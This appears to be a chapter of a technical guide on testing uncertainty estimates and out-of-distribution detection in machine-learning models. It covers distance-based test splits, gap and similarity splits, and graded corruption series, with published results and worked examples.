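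The choice of layer matters because a classifier's last layers mostly keep the information that separates its training classes. In the toy example of vehicles and animals, the network confidently classified a deer as a vehicle, so in the last layer the deer probably lies close to the training images of vehicles. An earlier layer might still set it apart, but early layers also react strongly to lighting and noise. Raw pixels are even less useful. Hwang and Shin cite earlier work showing that most test images in common datasets lie outside the convex hull of the training images when the hull is computed from pixels, so almost everything would count as unfamiliar.

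Distances from different layers are also on different scales, so a threshold chosen for one layer can't be reused for another. The average of *M*² over the reference set equals the number of features, so a typical distance is about 1.4 with two features and 16 with 256. Nearest-neighbour distances also depend on the units of each feature. If the second feature is multiplied by ten, the Euclidean distance of (0, 2) from the origin becomes 20, while its Mahalanobis distance stays at 4.

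Finally, the features used to measure distance can come from the tested model or from an unrelated one. The tested model's features show which inputs are unfamiliar to that model, but they are least reliable when it represents a new kind of input much like its training data. Computing both distances takes little extra work once the inputs are collected, and inputs that are far from the training data in the unrelated model's features but close to it in the tested model's are good candidates for confident errors.

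### Removing the middle of the training data

A good uncertainty estimate should rise in gaps between clusters of training data as well as beyond their edges. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, noticed that the standard tests for predicting numerical quantities could not measure this, because they used test data drawn at random from the whole dataset. They instead made *gap splits* by sorting the data by one input variable, then tested on the middle third and trained on the outer two thirds. They repeated this for every input variable, so a dataset with eight variables has eight gap splits.

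Their comparison included three ways of estimating uncertainty. Ordinary training finds a single best set of weights. *Mean-field variational inference* learns a probability distribution for each weight but treats the weights as independent. The *linearised Laplace approximation* fits a normal distribution around the trained weights, including their correlations. The table gives the average log-likelihood (the NLL with its sign reversed, so higher is better) on a random split and on the gap splits, for networks with one hidden layer.

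| Dataset | Ordinary training | Mean-field | Linearised Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval | 5.75 → −885.5 | 6.04 → −1,961.5 | 6.40 → −15.7 |
| Energy | −1.02 → −67.8 | −0.75 → −42.4 | −0.82 → −6.5 |
| Power | −2.82 → −2.84 | −2.82 → −2.88 | −2.83 → −2.89 |
| Wine | −0.98 → −0.98 | −0.96 → −0.96 | −0.97 → −0.96 |

On the random split of the naval data, the methods look almost equally good. On the gap splits, the mean-field network makes large errors with very high confidence. The energy results suggest the same pattern but are noisy, with a standard error of 24 on the mean-field figure.

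Foong and colleagues explain why the mean-field method fails in gaps. Consider a network with one hidden layer whose units output $\phi(a)=\max(0,a)$, where each $a_i$ is a linear function of the input *x*. If the input weights are fixed and the output weights $W_i$ are independent, the variance of the output is

$$\mathrm{Var}[y(x)]=\sum_i \mathrm{Var}[W_i]\,\phi(a_i(x))^2+\mathrm{Var}[b],$$

where *b* is a constant that the network adds to its output. Each squared term is a convex function of *x*, so the sum is too. Between two points, a convex function never exceeds the larger of its values at those points. The network therefore can't be more uncertain inside a gap than at both of its edges. Its uncertainty can still grow outside the data, so a test made only of inputs beyond the training range could miss this fault completely.

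The proof covers only this simplified network, but the failure seems to be more general. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) tested models on two clusters of data in five dimensions. Mean-field networks and Monte Carlo dropout networks, which estimate uncertainty by randomly switching off units, were often more confident between the clusters than at them. Exact inference in a closely related model gave the expected rise in uncertainty between them.

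The power and wine results show that a gap isn't always difficult. The relationship between inputs and output may continue across it, or the other variables may contain enough information to fill it in. To check whether a gap is difficult, the tester can train a second model on the same amount of data drawn from the whole range, keeping some of the middle third for testing. If the second model is no more accurate in the middle than the one trained with the gap, the gap removed little useful information, and the first model's high confidence in the middle isn't a fault.

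Scores on gap splits also need to be compared with scores on the random split. A variant of the Laplace method that draws random weights instead of linearising the network scored 2.20 on the naval gap splits, far better than −15.7. But it scored only 3.19 on the random split, against 6.40 for the linearised version, because it fits the data poorly everywhere.

### Splitting molecules and proteins by similarity

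Datasets of molecules and proteins contain many close relatives, so a random split puts near-copies of training examples in the test set. Researchers often try to avoid this by splitting the data by date, protein family or a limit on similarity. Ektefaie and colleagues measured the overlap that such splits leave, defined as the share of test examples with a close relative in the training set. In a benchmark for recognising distantly related proteins, a split by family left 97% overlap and a split by superfamily left 71%. Two models were half as accurate on the superfamily split as on the family split. In protein–ligand data, a split by collection date left 76% overlap and one based on sequence similarity left 91%.

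Their method, SPECTRA, replaces the single split with a series in which overlap steadily falls:

1. The tester decides when two examples count as similar. For general protein data, Ektefaie and colleagues use a match at more than 30% of aligned positions. For variants of one protein, they use at least one shared mutation.
2. The tester draws a graph that connects every pair of similar examples.
3. An algorithm visits the examples in random order. It keeps each one it reaches and deletes each of that example's neighbours with probability *s*. At *s* = 0.3, an example with ten neighbours loses about three of them.
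4. The tester splits the remaining examples 80:20 into training and test data, then trains and scores the model.
5. The tester repeats this for values of *s* from 0, which gives a random split, to 1, which leaves no similar pairs.

Ektefaie and colleagues vary *s* in steps of 0.05 and use three random splits per step, so they train each model 63 times. They plot performance against *s* and use the area under the curve to summarise how well the model generalises.

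Every model Ektefaie and colleagues tested got worse as overlap fell, some more than others. Logistic regression's AUROC for predicting whether tuberculosis bacteria resist the drug rifampicin fell from above 0.9 at *s* = 0 to about 0.5, the level of chance, at *s* = 1. Some neural networks stayed above 0.7. They connect this drop to the later failure of commercial tests built on the common resistance mutations, which misclassified many patients in regions where rarer mutations are widespread. Ektefaie and colleagues argue that a SPECTRA curve could have revealed this risk beforehand.

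Ektefaie and colleagues measured only predictive performance with SPECTRA, so using it to test uncertainty requires measuring confidence too. If mean confidence and accuracy are plotted at each level of overlap, the gap between the curves shows where overconfidence begins. Deleting neighbours also shrinks the training set, which may account for some of the decline in performance. Training on random subsets of the same sizes would show how much.

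Reports should also state whether they measure overlap as the share of test examples that resemble a training example, as Ektefaie and colleagues do, or as the share of training examples that resemble a test example. *Controllable Sequence Editing for Biological and Clinical Trajectories* (2025), which applies SPECTRA to patient records, uses the second definition. Suppose 10 of 800 training records are near-copies of 160 of the 200 test records, and no others are similar. Overlap is then 80% by the first definition and 1.25% by the second.

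Some tasks can be split into graded levels without measuring similarity. For programming problems, *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) defines distance by what a test problem shares with a training problem: the form of the solution, the story, the exact specification and the broad family of algorithm. The tests range from exact recall, through superficial changes, to new problems from the same domain. Each level has a clear meaning, but the levels are only ordered, so the steps between them may not be equal.

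### Sorting images by subject and style

Image benchmarks often treat a picture as OOD if its label is missing from the training classes. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that this is unreliable. "African bush elephant" counts as a new class although "African elephant" is a training class, and a picture with the new label "athlete" may show a T-shirt, which is a training class. They compare asking whether an image is OOD to asking how many grains of sand make a heap, and argue for measuring how far the image has shifted instead.

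Their benchmark, IS-OOD (Incremental Shift OOD), sorts about 11.6 million images from ImageNet-21K by their distance from ImageNet-1K, the 1,000-class dataset used for training. It measures semantic shift (changes in what a picture shows) separately from covariate shift (changes in how it looks). The measurements use features from CLIP, a network trained to give images and matching captions similar feature vectors.

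To separate the two kinds of shift, Long and colleagues developed a method called LAID (Language Aligned Image feature Decomposition). They wrote captions that combine a subject with a style, then altered either the subject or the style. From these captions they learned a rotation of CLIP's feature space. Changing the subject moves a caption further than changing the style does in the first half of the rotated features, and less far in the second half. Because CLIP gives images and captions comparable features, the same rotation works on images. In each half, they measured the distance from each image to its 10th-closest training image. They divided each of the two distances into eight levels, which gave a grid of 64 groups.

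LAID separates semantic from covariate information fairly well. CLIP correctly identified the subject of 67.5% of ImageNet-1K test images using only the semantic half, compared with 70.1% using all its features. Using only the covariate half, its accuracy was 7.3%, well above the 0.1% expected from guessing, so that half still contains some information about the subject.

Sorting existing images can't fill every group. The group with the highest covariate shift and the lowest semantic shift is empty, while the largest has about 840,000 images. Long and colleagues therefore generated a second dataset, Syn-IS, with 5,000 images per group in 51 styles such as watercolour and papercut.

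They tested eight OOD detectors on the same ResNet-50 classifier, measuring how well each distinguished one group at a time from ordinary ImageNet-1K test images. For most detectors, AUROC rose by nearly 40 points from the lowest semantic shift to the highest. Stronger covariate shift in the real images reduced AUROC slightly, by about 2 points per level for several detectors.

In the generated images, where the styles are more extreme, AUROC *rose* with covariate shift for five of the eight detectors because they were flagging images as OOD based on style. The effect was largest for a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, whose AUROC rose by 2.9 points per level of covariate shift, compared with 2.7 per level of semantic shift.

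A warning about a papercut dog is a false alarm only if the classifier recognises papercut dogs, although Long and colleagues treat sensitivity to style as a defect. A tester who wants to use IS-OOD to judge confidence should therefore also measure the classifier's accuracy on every group whose images belong to one of the training classes. Long and colleagues also suspect that detectors respond partly to traces left by the image generator, which complicates the use of generated images.

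### Reporting the distance with each test condition

Most test reports describe the shift from the training data only in words, such as "new objects in view", which makes results hard to compare. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) also gives a measured distance for one of its tasks, in which a robot arm learns to plug in a USB connector. A *safety critic*, a network that checks each proposed movement, estimates the risk of an accident and its own epistemic uncertainty. If either is too high, a separate recovery controller takes over.

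For the shifted condition, Shithil and Liu added unfamiliar objects and rearranged the cables. They computed Mahalanobis distances in the critic's features, using ordinary validation runs as the reference. Ordinary runs averaged about 1.2, and shifted runs were above 8.5. The critic missed 18% of unsafe runs in ordinary conditions and 43% in shifted ones, although its ECE rose only from 0.07 to 0.09.

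The distance shows that the shift was large for this critic. But the critic's hidden layers have 256 units, so a distance computed on one of them would be about 16 for a typical ordinary run, not 1.2. A smaller or rescaled feature vector would explain the difference, so a report should give the number of features and any scaling. Shithil and Liu describe the shifts in their two simulated tasks only in words. In one task, pulling a block from a stack, the critic's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe runs) fell from 0.93 to 0.80. Without a distance, a reader can't tell whether that fall was large for the size of the shift.

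They also varied the distance by changing the training data while keeping the test inputs fixed. They trained critics on 20, 100 or 200 failures in which the robot got stuck between two ports, then tested all of them on the same 50 new failures of that kind. Uncertainty fell as the number of training examples grew. Because the test inputs never changed, their difficulty can't explain the result, so this is a cleaner test of epistemic uncertainty than comparing two different sets of inputs. The experiment doesn't show whether the uncertainty was high enough to trigger the recovery controller.

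### When the distance misleads

A test becomes circular when the same distance selects the OOD inputs and serves as the detector. Suppose a tester takes 10,000 unlabelled images, calls the 500 with the largest Mahalanobis distance OOD, and then uses that distance to detect them. The AUROC is 1.0 by construction, even if the model classifies all 500 correctly. Worse, an image of a deer whose features lie among those of vehicles has a small distance, so it never enters the test, although the test should contain such inputs. Shithil and Liu avoid this by choosing their conditions by physical criteria and measuring the distance afterwards.

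IS-OOD may be mildly circular. The detector whose AUROC rose most with semantic shift on real images, by 6.6 points per level against 5.6 for the next best, also uses nearest-neighbour distance. It may simply be a good detector, since its features come from ResNet-50 rather than CLIP, and another detector was slightly ahead on the generated images. A tester can check for circularity by re-sorting the same inputs by something unrelated to the detectors, such as people's ratings of how unusual each image is, and seeing whether the detectors keep their order. Ranking unknown classes by their difficulty for a particular model carries a similar risk.

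Inputs farther from the training data are also not always harder to predict, as the power and wine data showed. An evaluator can check whether they are by dividing the inputs into bands by distance, labeling a random sample from each band, and comparing the model's accuracy across bands. The following numbers are invented.

| Mahalanobis distance | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
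| Below 2 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 2 to 4 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 4 to 6 | 0.78 | 0.90 | +0.12 |
| Above 6 | 0.55 | 0.84 | +0.29 |

Accuracy begins to fall at a distance of about 4, the start of the *transition region*, where accuracy drops from its ordinary level to an unacceptable one. The tester should draw borderline inputs from this region. If accuracy were 0.95 in every band, distance would measure how novel the inputs are but not how hard they are for the model, and the tester would need another way to find borderline inputs, such as altering ordinary ones until the model fails.

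Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023), in *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, fit a similar relationship for batches of traffic-sign images, predicting a batch's error rate from its statistical distance to the training data. They built the batches by mixing correctly and wrongly classified images in fixed proportions. This guarantees a full range of error rates, but it selects images by whether the model classified them correctly, so someone checking a test set should form the groups by distance alone.

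The most serious fault for safety is that the features may leave out safety-relevant details. Features that summarise a whole street scene may barely change when a child appears between two parked cars, so the picture still ranks as close to the training data. A tester can check for this by changing only a safety-relevant detail in an image, then changing only a harmless one, such as a shop sign, and comparing how much each change affects the distance. If the harmless change has the larger effect, testers shouldn't use the distance to choose test scenes.

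Unexplained variation in results can also reveal a property missing from the definition of distance. Ektefaie and colleagues found that one network's AUROC for rifampicin resistance varied widely between splits with the same *s*, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. This was partly due to where the mutations lay along the gene. The network did worse when the test mutations covered a different stretch from the training mutations, which the similarity rule had not taken into account. A model that reads much longer stretches of the sequence did not have this problem. When results differ sharply between test sets at the same measured distance, the tester should look for what else differs between them and add it to the definition.

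## Changing inputs step by step until accuracy falls

Sorting existing data by distance finds borderline inputs only if the data contains them. A tester who wants figures at 70 m, or photographs just dark enough to cause mistakes, may have to create them. In a *graded series*, the tester takes inputs with known labels, changes one factor in steps, and measures accuracy and confidence at each step. Any difference between steps is due to that factor because the inputs are otherwise identical.

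Researchers more often compare ordinary data with a structurally different dataset, which Sicking and colleagues call a rather rough approximation of continuous real-world shifts. That comparison has only two points, while a series of gradually changed inputs shows where between them accuracy falls and whether confidence falls in the same place.

### Choosing a factor and its steps

Image corruptions are the most common factor. Software adds noise, blur, fog or compression to test photographs, usually at five fixed severities. For motion blur, Lehmann and colleagues set the five severities by averaging 3, 5, 9, 15 or 21 neighbouring pixels. For cloud, they cover from about 20% of a satellite image to all of it, and add matching shadows. They corrupt the raw image before preprocessing, because a deployed system would also have to normalise a cloudy image using statistics from its training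 data.

Rotation and occlusion work the same way, with the angle or the hidden share of the object as the scale. Distance takes more thought. An object of height *H* at distance *d* appears in the image with a height of

$$h=\frac{fH}{d}$$

pixels, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. With *f* = 1,000, a person 1.75 m tall is 88 pixels high at 20 m, 44 at 40 m, 22 at 80 m and 18 at 100 m. Equal steps in metres are therefore very unequal steps in pixels. Shrinking a picture imitates the loss of detail but not the haze, so a simulator or a recording of a car approaching a real person is better. In a recording, the close frames also supply a reliable label for the distant ones.

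Inputs other than images can also be changed step by step. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) used a model that predicts clicks on advertisements from 13 numerical and 26 categorical features. They gave each categorical value the same probability of being replaced with a random one, and raised that probability step by step.

Interpolation needs no named factor at all. The tester picks two inputs $x_0$ and $x_1$ and computes the points between them:

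$$x_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\,x_0+\lambda x_1,\qquad 0\le\lambda\le 1.$$

Interpolating directly between two inputs can give plausible results for a table of measurements. For photographs it gives a double exposure that a camera wouldn't normally take, so testers may prefer to interpolate inside an image generator. If both ends show cats, the intermediate pictures should too, but someone has to check. If one end shows a cat and the other a car, the pictures near the middle have no right answer, and confidence near 0.5 is correct for them. The tester can show the intermediate pictures to several people and use the share who answer "cat" as the target.

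### A warning that comes 26 metres late

Suppose a detector decides whether a figure at the roadside is a person. The tester shows it the same set of people, posters and bins at five distances. The numbers are invented.

| Distance | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 40 m | 0.95 | 0.96 | +0.01 |
| 60 m | 0.88 | 0.93 | +0.05 |
| 80 m | 0.72 | 0.90 | +0.18 |
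| 100 m | 0.50 | 0.86 | +0.36 |

Suppose the system needs an accuracy of at least 0.90. By linear interpolation between the values at 40 and 60 m, accuracy falls to 0.90 at 40 + 20 × 0.05/0.07, or about 54 m. Mean confidence falls to 0.90 only at 80 m, where accuracy is already 0.72, so a warning based on mean confidence comes about 26 m late.

Whether the 26 m matters depends on the car's speed. With the half-second reaction time and dry-road braking assumed earlier for the pedestrian detector, a car at 50 km/h stops within 23 m, so it can stop in time without a warning between 54 and 80 m. At 100 km/h it takes about 78 m to stop, so nearly all of the range where the warning is missing lies within its stopping distance. A calibration error averaged over all five distances (0.12 here) would not show this.

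Mean confidence can also mislead. A mean of 0.90 could come from a detector that gives every figure 0.90, or from one that gives half of them 0.99 and the rest 0.81. If the system acts only on scores above 0.90, it would ignore every figure from the first detector but act on half of those from the second. The tester should therefore also plot the share of confident errors at each step.

The estimate of 54 m rests on two points that are 20 m apart. A sensible rule is to keep halving the interval in which accuracy crosses the limit until the interval is too short to matter. If a new step at 50 m gives an accuracy of 0.94, the estimated crossing moves to about 57 m. If another at 55 m gives 0.92, the estimate becomes 57.5 m and the tester can stop. The warning would then be 22 or 23 m late.

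Accuracy in the table falls by 2, 7, 16 and 22 points over the four intervals. The decline steepens between 40 and 80 m, so new steps belong there rather than between 20 and 40 m, where accuracy barely changes. Accuracy is still falling steeply at 100 m, so the team would have to test at longer distances to find where the detector becomes useless.

The distance at which mean confidence crosses the threshold is harder to locate because the confidence curve is flat. Around 80 m, confidence falls by only 0.0015 to 0.002 per metre, so an error of 0.01 in the mean shifts the crossing by 5 to 7 m. Any estimate of how late confidence crosses should therefore include a range, whose width depends partly on the number of inputs per step.

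Test series often have too few steps in the range where accuracy falls. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested two small vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 100 photographs of food and on versions degraded in six ways at three severities each. The models had to pick the right dish from four options. One of them, Qwen2-VL-2B, had an accuracy of 0.99 on the originals. With brightness reduced to 50%, 30% and 15% and noise added, its accuracy was 0.99, 0.92 and 0.22. Almost all of the drop came between the last two settings, and three or four more settings between them would have shown how accuracy fell.

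Under the other five degradations, accuracy stayed at 0.87 or above, so those series end too early to show whether the model's confidence would fall along with a large drop in accuracy.

### The 2019 benchmark

Graded corruption became a standard way to test uncertainty estimates largely through the work of Ovadia and colleagues. They trained image classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (a larger set of photographs). For MNIST, they rotated the digits or shifted them sideways by increasing amounts. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they applied 16 corruptions at five intensities, giving 80 altered versions of each test set. They also tested an advertising model on categorical data and a text classifier, though they tested the text classifier on topics it had never seen instead of on a graded series.

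They compared an ordinary network with six alternatives: temperature scaling (fitted on clean validation data), Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference, final-layer versions of dropout and variational inference that need less computation, and an *ensemble*, which averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks.

Calibration on ordinary data did not usually carry over to shifted data. The table gives quartiles of ECE over all corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

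| Method | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

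On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling beats the ensemble at the lower quartile, where corruptions are mild. At the upper quartile, its error is 0.180, compared with 0.110 for the ensemble. A team that compared the two only on mild corruptions would pick the wrong method for severe ones. In the advertising task, temperature scaling is worse than no scaling, with a median ECE of 0.113 against 0.097.

Ensembles scored best on most measures, and five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble. Doubling the width of a single network didn't help, so the advantage probably isn't just due to size. But the ranking was different on the digits, where variational inference had the worst accuracy on ordinary images and the best scores under heavy shift. On CIFAR-10 it did worse than ensembles, and Ovadia and colleagues found it hard to get working on ImageNet. Results on an easy dataset are therefore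 a poor basis for choosing a method for a hard one.

### Repetitions with newer models

The 2019 finding that ECE rises with corruption severity no longer holds for every model. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested six image classifiers on ImageNet with 19 corruptions at five severities. As severity increased, ECE rose in the three older designs but fell in the three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA), even though their accuracy also fell.

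The newer models start out underconfident. ConvNeXt classifies 86.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, but its confidence is too low, which gives it an ECE of 0.094. Corruption lowers accuracy more than confidence, which cancels part of the initial error. ECE can therefore improve even if confidence does not respond to the corruption. For example, a model that always returns a confidence of 0.75, and whose accuracy over four steps is 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, has an ECE of 0.10, 0.05, 0 and 0.05. A graded series should therefore show the signed gap between confidence and accuracy at each step, and ideally the curves for both.

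Hekler and colleagues also retrained the models on photographs of skin lesions and tested them on corrupted versions, using 15 alterations that included black corners and stray characters. The old pattern returned, and ECE rose with the error rate in every architecture they tried, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They suspect that the good results on ImageNet come from pretraining on huge numbers of similar pictures. Those results are therefore weak evidence that a model will be well calibrated on medical images.

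Lehmann and colleagues found the same pattern in satellite images. Under cloud, the average accuracy of their 16 encoders fell from 0.84 to 0.34 at severity 3 and 0.15 at severity 5, and nearly all the encoders became overconfident. Ranking predictions by confidence also stopped being useful. On clean images, discarding the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence raised accuracy among the rest, but this gain shrank to about zero as severity increased.

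Ferdous's low-light series shows the same failure in a different kind of model. As the accuracy of Qwen2-VL-2B fell from 0.99 to 0.22, the confidence it stated in words fell by 0.03, and the average probability it gave to the words of its own answer fell by 0.06. This average probability separated right answers from wrong ones very well in most conditions, with an AUROC of 0.92 on the original photographs, but at the darkest setting its AUROC was 0.62, with a 95% interval of 0.48 to 0.75 that includes chance. Ferdous is a single independent researcher who used 100 photographs and two small models, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but such a large fall in accuracy at almost constant confidence is too large to be a sampling accident.

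The newer results on temperature scaling are consistent with those of the 2019 study. Lehmann and colleagues found that it barely changed the average ECE of encoders pretrained on satellite images under medium cloud (0.400 before, 0.403 after). For EVA, it raised ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and 0.034 at severity 5. On Ferdous's darkest photographs, it raised ECE from 0.650 to 0.756. A correction fitted on ordinary data therefore needs to be tested on progressively harder inputs before anyone relies on it at the edge of a model's competence.

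Accuracy at each step can also hide changes in individual predictions. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models and found that mild corruption can *raise* accuracy while the probabilities behind the answers get worse. If 6 of 100 answers change from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong, accuracy rises by two points although ten answers have changed. Evaluators can see these changes if they follow the same inputs through the series and report those that started right separately from those that started wrong, as Sui and colleagues do. They selected images whose predictions respond to corruption, so their results don't show how common the effect is in an ordinary sample.

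### Pairs that differ in one artefact

Some changes have no natural scale. For example, a photograph of a skin lesion either contains a ruler or doesn't. A *matched pair* of photographs isolates the ruler's effect by showing the same lesion with and without it. Comparing photographs of different lesions isn't enough, because doctors may be more likely to measure lesions that look suspicious, and then the two groups differ in more than the ruler.

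Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) built two such benchmarks for *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*. They split a dermatology dataset by whether each image contained a ruler, and a breast ultrasound dataset by whether each image contained written annotations. They trained classifiers only on images without these artefacts and used the 250 skin images and 228 ultrasound images that had them as the unfamiliar inputs. In each unfamiliar image, they outlined the artefact by hand, covered it with pixels from elsewhere in the image, and smoothed the edges. They avoided generative models because a generated patch might introduce a new artefact or change the diagnosis.

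On some images containing an unfamiliar ruler, the classifier was as confident as on ordinary images, though one might expect the ruler to lower its confidence. Anthony and Kamnitsas suggest that a ruler can resemble intensity patterns that the network has learned to associate with a diagnosis.

They then compared 16 uncertainty scores. The table gives the AUROC of two of these scores for one network, ResNet18, in novelty detection (here, detecting the artefact) and in failure detection.

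| Score | Ruler: novelty | Ruler: failure | Annotation: novelty | Annotation: failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.53 |

The class probability is useless for detecting a ruler and mediocre for detecting wrong diagnoses. The distance detects the artefact fairly well but is close to chance at detecting wrong ultrasound diagnoses. Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend using both, which means declining more images.

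Comparing the pairs also showed that some diagnoses were right only because of the artefact and became wrong without it, which accuracy alone would not have revealed. When Anthony and Kamnitsas kept only confident predictions, these diagnoses made up a larger share of the remaining predictions on images with artefacts. The network then looks more trustworthy than it is, and its accuracy could drop at a hospital that uses rulers differently.

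A tester can score a set of pairs by counting how each diagnosis changes. Suppose that, of 250 pairs, the classifier gets 170 right both with and without the ruler, 30 only without it, 15 only with it and 35 in neither case. Accuracy is 200/250 = 0.80 without the ruler and 185/250 = 0.74 with it. If mean confidence rises from 0.82 to 0.85 when the ruler is added, the ruler makes the classifier less accurate but more confident.

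Editing can leave traces, and a classifier might react to those instead of the missing ruler. To check for this, the tester can cover and smooth a random patch of plain skin in images that never had a ruler. If the classifier isn't reacting to the traces, its confidence should hardly change.

Testers can also make pairs by adding an object to a plain image. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) uses images from Heidelberg University made by electronically superimposing rulers on plain photographs of lesions. This leaves the original photograph untouched, and the tester can fade the ruler in gradually to get a graded series. However, a pasted ruler casts no shadow and may look unlike a real one. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) uses a generative model, which Anthony and Kamnitsas avoided, to remove rulers, pacemakers and chest drains. This is much faster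 than editing by hand, but a specialist should confirm that the disease still looks the same afterwards.

### How soon uncertainty responds

A car driving into a tunnel goes from daylight to near darkness in about a second. Still images at different brightnesses may show that uncertainty is high in the dark, but not how long it takes to rise. Measuring that delay requires continuous recordings with a label for every frame.

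When an uncertainty estimate triggers braking, this delay is critical. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (Cheng et al., 2023) gives the example of a car whose perception runs at 10 frames per second and at some point starts missing an object. The car keeps moving until a monitor detects the error, and if that takes too long, even full braking comes too late.

Part of the delay often comes from smoothing. Many systems average over recent frames so that one bad frame doesn't cause an alarm. Suppose the reported confidence is 0.8 times the previous value plus 0.2 times the new frame's, and that the raw confidence drops at the tunnel entrance from 0.95 to 0.40. After *n* frames the system reports

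$$0.40+0.55\times 0.8^{\,n}.$$

If the system reacts below 0.60, it has to wait five frames. That is half a second, or 11 m at 80 km/h, even though the network responded at once. An estimator that runs less often than the detector adds further delay. If the camera adjusts to the dark within half a second, the alarm arrives just as the detector has recovered.

For each entry, a useful test records when accuracy falls, when uncertainty crosses the threshold, and when uncertainty comes down again. The slowest responses matter more than the average. The recordings also need long stretches without sudden changes, because otherwise an estimator that constantly raises alarms would have a perfect response time.

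*Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2018) shows why those stretches are needed. In its simulated crashes, a measure of epistemic uncertainty peaked between 1.17 and 5.17 seconds before impact, which would often be enough time to act. But every peak in the plot is followed by a crash because the analysis looks back from crashes. Measuring how often uncertainty peaks without a crash requires data from uneventful driving.

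The whole system can respond even later. In *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (2025), a simulated driving agent receives information on how disturbed its perception currently is. It drives slowly while its perception is disturbed and, after some delay, closes the distance to the car in front once the disturbance ends. The agent receives the information directly, so the delay lies in its driving and would be missed by timing only the uncertainty estimate.

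### Where altered inputs mislead

Severity levels are not comparable across corruptions. At severity 3, the encoders that Lehmann and colleagues tested had an average accuracy of 0.66 under motion blur, 0.34 under cloud and 0.15 under sensor noise. The effect of a single setting can also vary between images, since a nine-pixel blur covers more ground in a coarse satellite image than in a sharp one. An average over "all corruptions at severity 3" therefore mostly reflects how someone chose the settings. It makes more sense to compare corruptions at equal accuracy, for instance by comparing mean confidence where accuracy in each series falls to 0.70.

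The choice of corruption also affects which model looks best. Swin-Tiny, one of the 16 encoders, had the lowest ECE under cloud from severity 2 onwards but ranked in the middle under motion blur. A team should test the factors it expects in use and check whether the model's developers used them in training. Many training recipes for general image models include blur and colour changes as augmentation. A blur series is partly familiar to such a model, so good results on it are weak evidence of how the model will perform in fog.

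Changing one factor at a time misses the effects of combinations. A detector might reach 0.95 accuracy at 40 m in daylight and 0.94 at 20 m at dusk, but only 0.78 at 40 m at dusk. A full grid of factors soon becomes too large to test, so one compromise is to find the light level at which accuracy just begins to fall and repeat the distance series there.

Software also imitates real conditions imperfectly. For example, multiplying brightness by 0.15 doesn't reproduce the long exposure, camera shake and odd colours of a photograph taken in the dark. Hekler and colleagues found the same contrast between old and new models on ImageNet-V2, a set of real photographs collected later, which suggests that synthetic series can at least show the correct direction of such a difference. ImageNet-A, their other real set, is weaker evidence about the older models because its creators chose pictures that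 ResNet-50, one of the six classifiers, gets wrong. A team that relies on altered images should collect real ones for one or two steps and check whether accuracy and confidence match the curves from the altered images.

Finally, a large enough change may make the original label wrong, so the series has to stop before that point. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, and a model that reads it as a 9 is right. Lehmann and colleagues left synthetic cloud out of their tests on segmentation (labelling every pixel) because the labels in one of the datasets mark real clouds, and adding synthetic cloud would have made those labels wrong.

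Darkening a photograph, by contrast, leaves its label true. A nearly black photograph of a pizza still shows a pizza, but perhaps nobody could tell. In that case the model is not at fault for low accuracy, though it is still at fault for high confidence. Qwen2-VL-2B had an accuracy of 0.22 with four options, so it should not have stated a confidence of 0.87, whether or not a person could have recognised the food. To tell a weak model from an impossible task, the tester can have several people label a sample from each step without seeing the originals. The model should ideally match them up to the step where they begin to fail. After that step, the tester should expect only that the model's confidence falls.

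## Using classes the model was never taught

A classifier trained only on vehicles and animals has no right answer to give for a mushroom, so the tester can only check whether its confidence drops. A darkened photograph of a pizza still has a right answer if the model was taught to recognize pizza, so the tester can also check accuracy. The most useful unknown classes resemble the known ones, because a classifier that gives a chest X-ray low confidence may still be 96% sure that a teddy bear is an animal.

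Testers usually report novelty-detection AUROC, and many also report FPR95. To compute FPR95, they set the threshold so that the model accepts 95% of images from known classes, then measure the share of images from unknown classes that it also accepts.

### Removing a class or borrowing one

A tester can make a class unknown by leaving it out of training. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used collection of benchmarks, describes a common version: training on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and treating the other four as unknown. All the images come from the same source, so the known and unknown ones differ mainly in what they show. But the reduced task is simpler than a real one, and the tester has to train a new model for it.

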